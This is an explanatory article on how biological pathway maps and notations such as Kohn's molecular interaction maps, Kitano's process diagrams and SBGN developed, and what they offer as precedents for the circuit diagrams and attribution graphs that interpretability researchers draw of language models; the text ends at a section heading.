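# Biological pathway maps and systems biology notation as precedents for mechanism diagrams

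## What pathway maps and neural network circuit diagrams show

A mechanism diagram shows the parts of a system and how they act on one another to produce a behaviour. In molecular biology, the usual kind is the pathway map, a drawing of one or more pathways that is typically laid out by hand. A pathway is a named set of molecular reactions or influences that curators, the specialists who compile biological databases, treat as one unit. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a pathway can, for example, lead a cell to build a fat or a protein, turn a gene on or off, or start to move.

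Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, also draw mechanism diagrams. These show how numerical units inside the program produce its output, such as the next word of a sentence. They look much like biological pathway maps, with labelled shapes connected by arrows. A reader of either needs to know what the shapes and arrows stand for and what the diagram leaves out.

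### Molecules and their states

Most genes carry the instructions for a protein or part of one. A protein consists of one or more long, folded chains of amino acids, and the gene's DNA sequence determines the order of the amino acids. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to NHGRI's glossary entry *Gene*.

An enzyme is a catalyst, almost always a protein. It speeds up one particular chemical reaction without being consumed, so the same molecule can work repeatedly. Metabolites, such as the sugar glucose, are the intermediates and products of metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell breaks down food and builds what it needs.

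Proteins also bind to each other. A complex is a stable set of two or more molecules that works as a unit. The term mostly excludes brief contacts. For example, *What is a macromolecular complex?*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, excludes the contact between an enzyme and the molecule it changes, with a few exceptions.

Phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group, a small cluster of phosphorus and oxygen atoms, to another molecule. Enzymes called kinases transfer phosphate groups to proteins from ATP, the cell's common energy carrier, and enzymes called phosphatases remove them. According to Macmillan's textbook caption *Phosphorylation and dephosphorylation*, adding the group typically activates a protein and removing it typically deactivates the protein. A phosphate group has the opposite effect at some sites on some proteins. Each form of a molecule,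 such as phosphorylated or bound to a partner, is called a state.

### MEK and ERK

The kinases MEK and ERK are a convenient small example. MEK activates ERK by adding phosphate groups to it, and active ERK phosphorylates other proteins. Phosphatases inactivate ERK by removing its phosphate groups. A drug that inhibits MEK therefore lowers the amount of active ERK, because the phosphatases keep removing phosphate groups that MEK no longer replaces.

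The pair belongs to a longer chain, which Lake, Corrêa and Müller (2016) trace from outside the cell inwards in *Negative feedback regulation of the ERK1/2 MAPK pathway*. A signalling molecule binds to a receptor in the cell's outer membrane. Several helper proteins gather at the receptor and switch on a protein called Ras. Ras draws a kinase, Raf, to the membrane, where Raf becomes active. Raf activates MEK by phosphorylating it, and MEK does the same to ERK. Biologists have identified more than 150 proteins that ERK phosphorylates, but the review *Mitogen-Activated Protein (MAP) Kinase Scaffolding Proteins* lists ERK as the only target of MEK described at the time.

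ERK also acts back on the proteins that activate it. "MEK" refers to two closely related proteins, MEK1 and MEK2, and "ERK" likewise refers to ERK1 and ERK2. Active ERK phosphorylates MEK1 at its 292nd amino acid, which makes MEK1 less active. ERK also phosphorylates Raf and several proteins earlier in the pathway, mostly with the same dampening effect.

### Nodes, edges, direction and sign

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. An interaction network is a graph whose nodes are molecules and whose edges are recorded interactions, so MEK and ERK would be two nodes joined by an edge.

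Some edges have no direction. If an experiment shows only that two proteins bind, the evidence implies no flow in either direction, as EMBL-EBI's *Graph theory* explains, and a plain line is the right way to draw the edge. Biologists know that MEK activates ERK, so they can draw a directed edge, or arc, as an arrow from MEK to ERK. An edge can also have a weight, a number that might represent the strength of an effect or the reliability of the evidence.

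An arc can have a sign as well. Activation is positive, and by a common convention it gets an arrowhead. Inhibition is negative and gets a blunt bar. Written in a line, the drug and its effects look like this:

inhibitor ⊣ MEK → ERK ⊣ Raf

The overall effect of one node on another is the product of the signs along the path between them, with each activation counted as +1 and each inhibition as −1. The path from the inhibitor to ERK has one inhibition and one activation, which gives −1, so the drug lowers ERK's activity. The path continues to Raf through a second inhibition, which gives +1, so the drug should raise Raf's activity. *ETS-targeted therapy*, a paper on cancer drugs, describes how MEK inhibitors do this by relieving Raf of ERK's normal inhibition. Raf activates MEK, so this works against the drug, to a degree that depends on quantities the signs don't include.

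Feedback occurs when a path leads back to the node it started from. MEK activates ERK and ERK inhibits MEK, so the signs around the loop multiply to −1 and the feedback is negative. A rise in MEK's activity raises ERK's, which pushes MEK's back down. If the product were +1, the feedback would be positive and the rise would reinforce itself.

Arrows in biology mean several different things. The arrow from MEK to ERK means "acts on", while an arrow from glucose to its phosphorylated form means "turns into". Both uses are common, and *Microbiome modeling*, a beginner's guide, lists both mass flow and activation as possible meanings of a directed edge. One could also draw the MEK example the second way, with an arrow from unphosphorylated ERK to phosphorylated ERK and MEK attached to the arrow as the catalyst. The Systems Biology Graphical Notation, a community standard, has three separate diagram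 languages for drawing the same molecules from different points of view. Arrows that mean "acts on" can also represent different mechanisms. Ras acts on Raf by bringing it to the membrane, whereas MEK acts on ERK by phosphorylating it, but the two arrows look identical in a simple drawing.

Some interactions also involve more than two molecules. When MEK phosphorylates ERK, for example, it converts unphosphorylated ERK and ATP into phosphorylated ERK and ADP, so the reaction involves four substances besides MEK. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* (Winterbach, Van Mieghem and colleagues, 2013) draws part of the ERK pathway twice, first with several types of node and relationships among more than two molecules, then with one type of node and links only between pairs. It describes the richer drawing as useful for studying a small subsystem, and the simpler one as suited to searching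 for patterns across a great many interactions, where extra types of node and link get in the way.

### Metabolic, signalling and gene-regulatory networks

Biologists commonly distinguish three kinds of molecular network, and an edge means something different in each. In a metabolic network, the nodes are metabolites, often with separate nodes for the reactions, and the edges represent the flow of matter as one substance turns into another. One example is the breakdown of food into energy-carrying molecules.

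A signalling network carries a signal from outside a cell to the inside. Its nodes are mostly proteins, and the signal passes between them as a change of state. The phosphate group that ERK gains comes from ATP, so the arrow from MEK to ERK does not represent material moving from one protein to the other.

In a gene-regulatory network, the nodes are genes and the edges show which genes turn others on or off. Each edge abbreviates an indirect process in which one gene carries the instructions for a transcription factor, a protein that controls how much the cell uses another gene.

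Real cells mix all three. Many of ERK's targets are transcription factors, so a signal that arrives through MEK changes which genes the cell uses. Some of those genes encode proteins that shut the pathway down, including phosphatases that act on ERK. This creates a second negative feedback loop that runs through both signalling and gene regulation. It is slower because the cell must first make new protein, whereas Lake and colleagues call direct phosphorylation nearly instantaneous. A diagram of signalling alone would show only the fast loop. NHGRI also notes that many pathways have no real boundaries and that pathways often work together.

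### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and fragments of words called tokens, and produces more text one token at a time. It has many layers of artificial neurons between input and output. Each neuron combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number, called its activation. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the network predicts text well, and nobody writes the rules that the neurons follow. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare such models to living organisms because both are complex systems whose mechanisms emerged without anyone intending them.

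In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised an answer to a similar sentence. The output alone is not enough to tell which.

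Individual neurons in a neural network are hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues describe a typical neuron as having several functions that seem unrelated, so they work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that researchers take to represent one concept, where "direction" means a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. In practice, they train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original and use its units as the features. To name a feature, a person reads passages of text that activate it. If the passages are mostly about Texas, the person labels the feature "Texas". The same researchers caution against pressing the comparison between features and biological cells too far, because a cell is well defined and the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

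A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a computation. Some researchers, including Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, also require it to be the minimal part of the model's computation that performs a specific task. In the Dallas example, the circuit works roughly like this: features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital" because it makes the name of a capital city more likely as the next word. Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", and the model produces "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

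Such an account is based on an attribution graph. Its nodes include the features active on one prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output. Most of the terms from the MEK example apply, since the edges have direction, sign and weight, but there is no feedback because the edges run only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. Researchers can also suppress a group of features while the model runs and watch what changes, which is the counterpart to using the MEK inhibitor. A supernode is a group of features that a person or program treats as one labelled node, so the single box marked "Texas" in the published diagram may stand for several features.

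An attribution graph also applies to far fewer cases than a pathway map. An arrow from MEK to ERK on a pathway map is a general statement about cells. In the review that opens with the comparison to organisms, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces". They write that such a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 on one occasion, but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

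### More parts than a reader can follow

The chain from receptor to ERK is short, but the system around it is large. ERK has more than 150 targets, each with its own interactions, and many of the proteins have numerous states. Lake and colleagues list eight sites at which ERK phosphorylates FRS2α, a helper protein near the receptor. If each site can carry a phosphate group or not, independently of the others, this one protein has 2⁸, or 256, possible forms, and every further site doubles the number. Biologists call this growth combinatorial explosion, and it produces too many forms for any figure to show.

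Neural networks present the same difficulty with larger numbers. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a small fraction are active on any one prompt, but even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, according to the companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. After a program removes the less influential nodes and edges, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The published diagram has a few labelled boxes. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

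So every drawing leaves things out, including the one-line drawing of MEK and ERK above, which omits ATP and the phosphatases. It stops at Raf and ERK, although the signal extends beyond them. It also merges MEK1 and MEK2 into one node, which hides the fact that MEK2 lacks the site through which ERK restrains MEK1. A student who wants to know what MEK does doesn't need these details, but a pharmacologist trying to predict the response to a MEK inhibitor may need the feedback in full.

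In *Signalling maps in cancer research*, Kondratova, Sompairac and colleagues (2018) advise people building large maps to settle the purpose, the type of diagram and the processes to include before drawing anything. The borders between processes are fuzzy and the same molecules take part in many of them, so the researchers limit each map to one biological function. For their map of DNA repair, they set the boundaries with specialists in the field.

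Biologists who draw pathways have always had to choose what to include. This section covers what they have learned about making that choice and how much of it applies to neural network diagrams.

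## Wall charts and informal arrows before 1999

### Metabolism on one sheet

Biochemists had worked out the first complete metabolic pathway, glycolysis, by about 1940. Glycolysis is a series of reactions that breaks down glucose, and a textbook could show it as a column of chemical names with arrows between them. In the first step, an arrow runs from glucose to glucose 6-phosphate. The enzyme's name, hexokinase, is written beside the arrow, and a small curved arrow shows ATP going into the reaction and ADP coming out.

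By the mid-1950s biochemists knew of dozens of metabolic pathways, and students of bacterial metabolism at the University of Leeds could memorise them without seeing how they fitted together. Their lecturer, Donald Nicholson, decided to put them all in one picture. Nicholson (2006), in *A Lifetime of Metabolism*, describes drawing the first chart in 1955 with stencils on tracing paper, which the university architect's department copied as blueprints. In 1960 a small biochemical firm, Koch-Light Laboratories, began to print it. The amino acid, carbohydrate and lipid pathways each had their own colour, and all of them joined a backbone of reactions that supplies the cell with energy. The chart went through 18 editions and 800,000 copies in 28 years. Hans Krebs, who had discovered one of the cycles in that backbone, based a lecture at Oxford on the chart.

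Gerhard Michal of the German company Boehringer Mannheim compiled two charts in 1965, one of metabolic pathways and one of larger-scale processes in the cell. ChemistryViews, an online chemistry magazine, reports that more than 700,000 copies were printed. Roche, which later took over the company, has stopped updating and distributing the charts after more than 50 years.

The charts gave an overview that no textbook page could, but some students were alarmed at the thought of having to memorise the whole thing, a reaction Nicholson called the "O-Hell Syndrome". For medical students he made a version that linked more than a hundred enzymes to the diseases that result when they are defective. Until his publisher digitised the chart, revising it meant sticking thousands of bits of paper to a large piece of cardboard. In his eighties he made small maps of single pathways and then animations,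 because static charts could not show metabolism as a changing process.

The first metabolic databases kept the style of the charts. EcoCyc, which covers the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, both date from the 1990s and showed metabolism as substances connected by arrows. KEGG's curators laid out their maps by hand, with a small circle for each metabolite and a box for each enzyme, and had to decide where each map would end. EcoCyc's software generated its drawings from the database. In both, users could click on an enzyme to look up its gene.

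### Why the style suited signalling poorly

The main question in metabolism is what each substance turns into, so an arrow from input to output shows the reaction directly. A reader can follow the carbon atoms of glucose down the page, and a label beside the arrow is enough to identify the enzyme.

Signalling diagrams are mainly about the enzymes. If an illustrator draws the chain from Raf to ERK in the metabolic style, each main arrow runs from one form of a protein to another, but the signal the reader wants to follow passes through the enzymes attached at the side.

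The metabolic style also takes a lot of space. MEK phosphorylates ERK at two sites, which gives ERK four possible forms. Showing every gain and loss of a phosphate group takes four nodes and eight arrows, while most biologists would just write MEK → ERK.

Often the illustrator didn't know the reactions anyway. A genetic experiment can show that one gene acts through another long before anyone finds out how their proteins interact. Until then, an illustrator can draw the influence but not the inputs and outputs of a reaction. So biologists drew signalling with arrows that meant "acts on", without agreeing on what else the arrows could mean.

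### One symbol, eight meanings

In 2009 the developers of the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) published examples of the resulting confusion to support their case for a standard. They found one symbol used with eight meanings in a single chart about cyclin, a protein that helps control cell division, and nine symbols used for one meaning across the wider literature.

They also reproduced five published drawings of the MAP kinase cascade, the type of kinase chain that includes Raf, MEK and ERK. The first shows only which proteins are related. The second adds the direction of influence, and the third adds the direction of the effect. The fourth shows biochemical effects, and the fifth shows chemical reactions. Even in the fifth drawing, the most detailed, identical arrowheads stand for catalysis, production and inhibition.

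The five drawings represent different amounts of knowledge without contradicting one another, and each could be right for the paper it came from. But an arrow from MEK to ERK looks the same whether the illustrator knew about the phosphorylation and left it out or knew only that one protein affects the other.

Some illustrators used colours, dashes or line thickness to separate the meanings. The SBGN developers objected that photocopying could remove the colours and that shrinking a figure could make the line styles indistinguishable. In their own notation, colour, dashes and line thickness carry no meaning.

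### What students make of arrows

The SBGN developers chose their examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how common the problem was. In *Arrows in Biology*, Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2018) provide a count, though for textbooks rather than research papers. They found arrows in 632 (52%) of the 1,214 figures in an introductory biology textbook, and an arrow's style had little correlation with its meaning. They found the same inconsistency when they looked more closely at 230 arrows in 86 figures from a second textbook.

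To classify the arrows, Wright and colleagues listed 73 specific meanings and grouped them into 12 categories. Many of the meanings, such as an animal's migration route or the axis of a graph, have nothing to do with pathways. But a single drawing of the ERK pathway could easily include arrows from four of the categories: transformation of energy or matter (phosphorylation), progression through a system (signalling), flow of information (gene regulation), and interaction (binding).

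The researchers then interviewed undergraduates about seven textbook figures, including a signalling pathway and a pathway that restrains cell division. The arrows confused the students and did not readily convey what the textbook writers had intended. The interviews were a harder test than reading the book, because the researchers had removed the numbered steps from several figures.

In an online survey, they also showed people arrows without context. Participants agreed on the meaning of only a few styles, and textbook illustrators did not always use those styles in the expected way. Liu (2019), in *Framing in Biology*, reproduces two of the clearer results. One arrow meant the inhibition of a chemical reaction to 65% of 189 respondents, and another meant a concentration gradient (a difference in the amount of a substance between two places) to 59% of 173 respondents.

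Liu repeated the survey with about 2,000 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and found weaker agreement. Only half made inhibition their first choice for the first arrow, and fewer than half chose a concentration gradient for the second. When Liu instead asked which arrow suited a concentration gradient, 28% picked the one that Wright's respondents had associated with it. The two surveys' percentages are not strictly comparable, because Liu asked students to rank several answers and Wright's group asked for one.

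Liu's interviews suggest how some of the misreadings arise. Students inferred the meaning of one arrow from another, reasoning that if a solid arrow meant the outcome was certain, a dashed one must mean it was uncertain. In pathway figures, a dashed arrow often means an indirect effect, which biologists may be certain of.

Students can also mistake an arrow that represents information for one that represents material. Textbooks write DNA → RNA → protein to summarise how a cell uses a gene. The first arrow stands for transcription, in which the cell builds an RNA molecule using the DNA as a template, without changing the DNA. In *DNA → RNA* (Wright, Fisk and Newman, 2014), 36% of 128 undergraduates described transcription as a chemical conversion of DNA into RNA, or thought that the RNA existed before the process began. One would expect the first error from a student who has learned to read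 arrows from metabolic pathways.

None of this shows that experienced biologists misread arrows as often. Someone who already knows that MEK is a kinase can work out what the arrow in MEK → ERK means, but prior knowledge helps least when the finding in the figure is new.

### Informal figures after the standards

Strict notations and machine-readable formats for pathways became available from around 2000, but most biologists kept drawing pathways as before. In *Pathway information extracted from 25 years of pathway figures*, Hanspers, Riutta and colleagues (2020) searched for these drawings in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Their search returned 235,081 images, many of which were not pathway figures. They sorted 15,406 by hand and used these to train an image classifier, which they used to narrow the results to 64,643 figures published from 1995 to 2019. In a random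 sample of 300, about 94% were pathway figures.

By then the archive was adding roughly 1,000 pathway figures a month, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 3% came from a pathway database. They did not count how many figures followed a standard notation, but after looking through many thousands they concluded that standardisation was "desperately needed".

The collection has since grown. The project, Pathway Figure OCR, counted 79,949 figures published from 1995 to 2021, and its *PFOCR Stats* lists 116,972 figures from 97,351 papers. Some of that increase reflects a larger archive. But according to *WikiPathways 2024*, a paper about a database that any researcher can contribute to, the vast majority of pathway knowledge still appears as static images from generic drawing programs, even though free pathway-drawing software exists.

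### The cost of storing a pathway as an image

A biologist who searches the literature for a gene will usually miss a paper that names it only inside a figure, because search engines index the caption but not the words in the image. Hanspers and colleagues therefore used optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into searchable text, to extract the names of human genes from figures. They found an average of 18.9 genes per figure, compared with 3.4 per paper from text mining of the abstract and body. Both averages exclude figures and papers with no detected genes.

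The figures contained 13,464 different human genes. The text-mining software did not find about half of these in the text of any of the papers, and 28% were absent from both WikiPathways and Reactome, another curated pathway database. These comparisons probably make the figures look slightly more informative than they are, because the OCR program expanded labels such as "WNT1-5" into five separate genes and in one case misidentified amino acid abbreviations as gene names.

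The program also recovered only names, so it could find MEK and ERK in a figure but not which one acts on the other. Hanspers and colleagues expected the arrows to be much harder to extract because they follow no standard, and noted that a curator has to interpret and investigate a pathway rather than just retrace it. By the time of *WikiPathways 2024*, the project had identified over 100,000 figures, and curators had converted a little over two dozen of them into full machine-readable models of what the diagrams show.

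Michal's chart, though carefully arranged, has the same drawback. A researcher writing for the Beilstein-Institut, a German chemistry foundation, wanted to know how many of the chart's reactions had a known equilibrium constant, a number that describes the balance a reaction settles into. There was no practical way to find out by computer, so the researcher coloured in the reactions by pencil on a sheet 1.4 metres wide.

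### Why biologists still draw this way

An informal figure is quick to make because the author needs no special software or training in a notation. Readers are also familiar with such figures. *Ten simple rules for designing graphical abstracts* recommends using arrows to connect text, pictures and charts into a "storyline". One drawing can go from a drug to a receptor to a shrinking tumour, which is awkward in a notation designed for molecules.

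The author can also fit the figure to one argument. Hanspers and colleagues compared 55 figures of the Hippo pathway, which controls organ size in animals, and no two contained the same set of genes. Four showed only the core pathway, 26 added a few genes that interact with it, and 25 connected it to other pathways. A single official map would have been too detailed for some of those papers and left out the main point of others.

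Informal figures also appear sooner than database entries. The earliest drawings of the Hippo pathway in the collection date from 2007, and 31 figures had been published before the pathway first entered a database in 2012. Some of the early figures use question marks for components that were still unknown. If the notation had required illustrators to specify every reaction, they would have had to guess or leave that part out.

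## The first strict notations: Kohn's interaction maps and Kitano's process diagrams, 1999 to 2006

### Kohn's map of the cell cycle

In 1999 Kurt Kohn of the US National Cancer Institute published a map of two systems in mammalian cells. One controls the cell cycle, in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides, and the other repairs damaged DNA. Cancers arise from defects in cell regulation, and Kohn wanted a diagram that biologists could use to look for faults, as engineers use circuit diagrams.

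The main rule of Kohn's *Molecular Interaction Map of the Mammalian Cell Cycle Control and DNA Repair Systems* is that each molecule appears only once, so all of a protein's interactions can be traced from one box. In an informal figure, a protein can appear in several places, and a reader who finds it once may miss some of its interactions. Kohn's map has a grid, and an index gives the coordinates of each molecule. *Molecular Interaction Maps of Bioregulatory Networks* (Kohn and Aladjem, 2004) compares these to the coordinates of towns on a road map. A few molecules, such as GTP, are exempt from the rule because they take part in so many reactions.

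Every interaction also has its own key, which leads to a short text with references. Part A of the map, which covers the cell cycle, has 115 molecules and 203 interactions, according to *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009). In interaction M4, at grid square C10, the proteins pRb and c-Myc activate the gene for a third protein, E-cadherin. Kohn notes that their effects are not additive, which suggests that both act on the same site and perhaps keep an unidentified inhibitor away from it. Lines on the map cannot show this kind of uncertainty, so Kohn put it in the notes along with the evidence.

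McIntosh and Curran, who study automatic text processing, wanted to know how much reading went into Kohn's notes. Kohn had cited 262 articles. An annotator with a biomedical background read 78 of them several times and marked 2,004 passages that supported 76 of the notes. For note M4, no single passage supported the whole sentence about additivity. The cited article also used the name "RB" where Kohn used "pRb", with no mention that both names refer to the same protein. Someone has to resolve such differences in naming before a map can show each protein in just one box.

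### Lines, dots and symbols

With one box per molecule, most of the information has to go into the lines. Kohn (2001), in *Molecular interaction maps as information organizers and simulation guides*, defined the symbols formally. These are the main ones:

| Interaction | How the line ends | What a dot on the line stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible binding | Barbed arrowhead at both ends | The complex |
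| Modification, such as phosphorylation | Barbed arrowhead at the protein, "P" at the other end | The modified protein |
| Conversion or transport | Solid arrowhead | |
| Action of an enzyme | Open circle | The enzyme bound to its target |
| Stimulation | Open triangle, with a bar behind it if the stimulus is essential | |
| Inhibition | Bar | |
| Combination of states | No arrowhead | Both states at once |

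The dots make the system work. A dot stands for whatever the interaction produces, and further lines can start or end there as if it were another box. One of Kohn's examples is a group of proteins that controls when a cell starts to copy its DNA. The transcription factor E2F1 binds to a partner, DP1:

E2F1 ←—•—→ DP1

The dot represents the pair of proteins. One line runs from it to a stretch of DNA next to the genes that E2F1 controls, because the pair can bind there. Another runs from the dot to pRb, which can bind to the pair and block those genes. A dot on that second line represents all three proteins bound together, and it could have lines of its own.

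Kinases can phosphorylate pRb, which prevents it from binding to the pair. To show this, Kohn drew a line from "P" to pRb, put a dot on it for phosphorylated pRb, and ran an inhibition line from that dot to the line between pRb and the pair. The inhibition line ends on another line because phosphorylation inhibits the binding and does not affect the pair itself. An informal figure would reduce this to "kinase ⊣ pRb ⊣ E2F1", which has the right signs but doesn't show that pRb acts by binding or that the kinase acts by preventing that binding.

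Kohn and Aladjem divide the symbols into reactions, which change molecules, and contingencies, which change how readily a reaction happens. Rxncon, a later text format for biological networks, uses the same division. Lines that cross do not interact, and colour is optional. Kohn's group later used red for all negative actions, so that a reader can find the overall sign of a path by checking whether the number of red steps is odd or even.

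### Combinatorial explosion

Kohn wanted a new notation mainly because a protein can take so many forms. A protein with n independent on/off sites has 2ⁿ states. Each state can change at any one of the n sites, so there are n × 2ⁿ one-way changes, or half as many reversible transitions (n × 2ⁿ⁻¹).

A protein with ten phosphorylation sites has 1,024 states and 5,120 reversible transitions. Kohn's maps draw the same protein as one box with ten modification lines. If every site affected the phosphorylation of every other, the map would need another 90 contingency lines, which would make it hard to read but is still far fewer than 5,120.

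Binding makes the numbers grow faster, because a site can then have more than two conditions and whole proteins can pair up. If two copies of the ten-site protein can bind in any of their states, there are 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 different pairs.

*Depicting signaling cascades* (Blinov, Yang and colleagues, 2006) describes a model in which just five proteins can form 356 different molecules and complexes, linked by 3,749 one-way reactions. The five are the receptor EGFR, the signalling molecule EGF that binds to it from outside the cell, and three proteins inside the cell called Grb2, Shc and Sos.

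The figure of 356 is easy to check by hand:

- One site on the receptor has four possible conditions: bare, phosphorylated, phosphorylated with Grb2 attached, or phosphorylated with Grb2 and Sos attached.
- The site that binds Shc has six, because Shc can itself gain a phosphate group and then pick up Grb2 and Sos. The inner part of a receptor therefore has 4 × 6 = 24 forms.
- A single receptor may or may not carry EGF, which makes 48.
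- Two receptors can pair up if both carry EGF, which adds 24 × 25 / 2 = 300.
- The other eight are EGF, Grb2, Sos, both forms of Shc and the three complexes these can form away from the receptor.

Most of the total comes from pairs of receptors, and the model already simplifies the receptor by merging two of its sites into one.

Nobody has observed all of these forms. The arithmetic gives the number that could exist if the sites are independent. Many may be rare or absent in a cell, but biologists seldom know which ones they can safely leave out.

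### Heuristic and explicit maps

Kohn called the 1999 type of map "heuristic". A line on it means that two molecules can interact, whatever else has happened to them, unless a contingency symbol indicates otherwise. The person drawing the map therefore doesn't have to know the order in which a complex assembles or list its possible states.

A computer simulation needs to have all of this settled. For that purpose Kohn defined "explicit" maps, on which a symbol stands for one exact form of a molecule and every reaction in the model has its own line. Kohn's example of the difference is a single step in a chain of kinases. With MEK and ERK in the two roles, and ignoring ERK's second site, the heuristic version is a line from active MEK to the phosphorylation of ERK, with the open circle that marks an enzyme. The explicit version has three reactions:

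1. Active MEK binds to ERK, at a rate set by a constant k₁.
2. The two separate again without any change, at a rate set by k₂.
3. The complex breaks up into phosphorylated ERK and active MEK, at a rate set by k₃.

Each reaction becomes one line in an input file for a simulation program, and one term in an equation. If M, E and C are the amounts of active MEK, unphosphorylated ERK and the complex, then

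rate of change of C = k₁ME − k₂C − k₃C

To change the model, a researcher adds or deletes lines in the file, and the program adjusts the equations. Kohn's demonstration was a small version of the pRb system with nine molecular species and eight reactions. Surprisingly, under some conditions in the simulation, pRb could strengthen the wave of E2F activity that it normally holds back.

An explicit map has to list states, so it faces the same combinatorial explosion as any other drawing that lists them. Kohn avoided this by simulating only small subsystems. A heuristic map can cover much more, but it can't be simulated.

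Kohn had earlier treated these as separate kinds of diagram. In *Depicting combinatorial complexity with the molecular interaction map notation* (2006), Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues instead describe them as different ways to interpret the same symbols, and add a third interpretation. Suppose a map has one binding line between A and B and another between B and C. Under the explicit interpretation, only the pairs AB and BC exist. Under the combinatorial interpretation, ABC exists too, because B can bind both partners at once. Under the heuristic interpretation, ABC may or may not exist, and the notes may specify which.

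The combinatorial interpretation is extremely compact. On the group's map of signalling from EGFR and related receptors, the line between Sos and Grb2 implies at least 16 different bindings, because Grb2 may be free or attached in any of seven ways, and Sos may or may not be phosphorylated. But identical lines can have three different meanings, so the mapmaker has to state which one applies, and a reader who sees the figure without its caption can't tell.

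### Lazebnik's radio

The best-known call for a formal notation is *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002). Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. About 10,000 papers on apoptosis were appearing every year, and their number seemed to make the process harder to understand. Lazebnik blamed the way biologists describe their findings, and tested the idea on an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

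Lazebnik suggests that biologists would start by getting funds to buy many identical working radios. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or shoot at the radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunctioned. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music and name it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. Eventually they would have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

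This would be enough to repair a radio with a burnt-out part, which looks and smells different from a good one, but not a radio with several adjustable parts out of tune, because those parts would look the same and be connected the same way as before. An engineer could fix either radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Circuit diagrams are standard, so anyone trained in electronics reads them the same way and can spot a familiar unit, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. They are also quantitative, giving the capacity of each capacitor, and they omit details such as its colour.

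Some biologists object that cells are too complex for this approach. Lazebnik replies that a method that fails on a radio is unlikely to do better on something more complicated. Others argue that biologists know too little to write formal descriptions. Lazebnik replies that the descriptions would help them find what they are missing. For example, when biochemists' measurements disagreed with their calculations, the discrepancy could lead them to an undiscovered enzyme.

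Lazebnik listed Kohn's 1999 notation among several promising languages but complained that it was not quantitative. This is a fair complaint about the 1999 map, which has no numbers for the strength or speed of any interaction. It is less fair to the explicit maps of 2001, which Lazebnik does not mention, because their lines have labels naming the rate constants and a table gives the values.

Getting the values is harder. A manufacturer can print a capacitor's value on its side, but Kohn and colleagues warn that rate constants measured in a test tube may differ greatly from those in a crowded cell. A radio's parts also stay where they were soldered, while Kohn and Aladjem point out that a cell's components constantly move about and interact differently depending on what they meet. Kohn therefore needed symbols that electronics does not. Lazebnik's case for a standard language still holds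 despite these differences, but the comparison with a radio makes the quantitative half of the task look easier than it is.

### Process diagrams and CellDesigner

Hiroaki Kitano of the Systems Biology Institute in Japan also took circuit diagrams as a model, but his notation, which he first proposed in 2003, was very different. *The Process Diagram*, a December 2004 document by Kitano, Matsuoka and colleagues, gives the reasons for it. It begins with the ambiguous arrows in an informal drawing of the ERK pathway. Two of them lead from ERK to two other proteins, and a reader could take them to mean that ERK is a complex that splits into those proteins. Another arrow, from a protein called RSK to itself, means that RSK moves into the nucleus.

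In a process diagram, each rounded box is a molecule in one particular state. Most arrows run from one state to the next, with a filled head for a chemical change and an open head for a move to another part of the cell. If another molecule affects the change, a line runs from it to the arrow, never to a box, and ends in a circle if the molecule promotes the change or a bar if it inhibits it. Raf therefore has several boxes, one for each state. An open arrow leads from Raf inside the cell to Raf at the membrane, and a line with a circle runs from Ras to that arrow. Further arrows lead to Raf with phosphate groups at two named positions, and each of these arrows has its own kinase attached.

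This is the metabolic style of the wall charts, applied to signalling despite the space it takes. Kitano and colleagues use MPF, a complex that drives cell division, to defend their use of arrows for changes of state. One kinase adds phosphate groups to MPF at two positions, and another adds one at a third. MPF stays inactive until a phosphatase removes the first two groups. In a drawing where arrows mean activation, only the phosphatase would get an arrow, and the steps that prepare MPF would be missing. A process diagram shows these steps in order and marks the active state with a dashed outline.

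The researchers acknowledged one inconsistency in the notation. The arrow from a gene to its RNA did not represent a change of state, because a gene doesn't turn into RNA. Strictly, the arrow should start from the nucleotides, the building blocks that the cell assembles into RNA. The researchers planned to use a dashed arrow as a shorthand.

Kitano's group also had software, which Funahashi, Matsuoka and colleagues describe in *CellDesigner*. Users draw networks from a defined set of symbols and can save them in a standard file format that simulation programs also read. The group had objected to Kohn's notation because it could not explicitly show the order of events and because no tool existed for drawing it efficiently.

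The first objection stood for some time. Cytoscape's *Molecular Interaction Maps*, a proposal on the wiki of a network-drawing program, describes the National Cancer Institute as still looking into what an editor would require. Kohn agreed that the second was true but didn't consider it a flaw. His maps show only what each molecule can do when it meets another, and in his view nothing else determines how the molecules behave. A map that doesn't impose a sequence or a function also leaves people free to propose new ones.

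### What each notation makes easy

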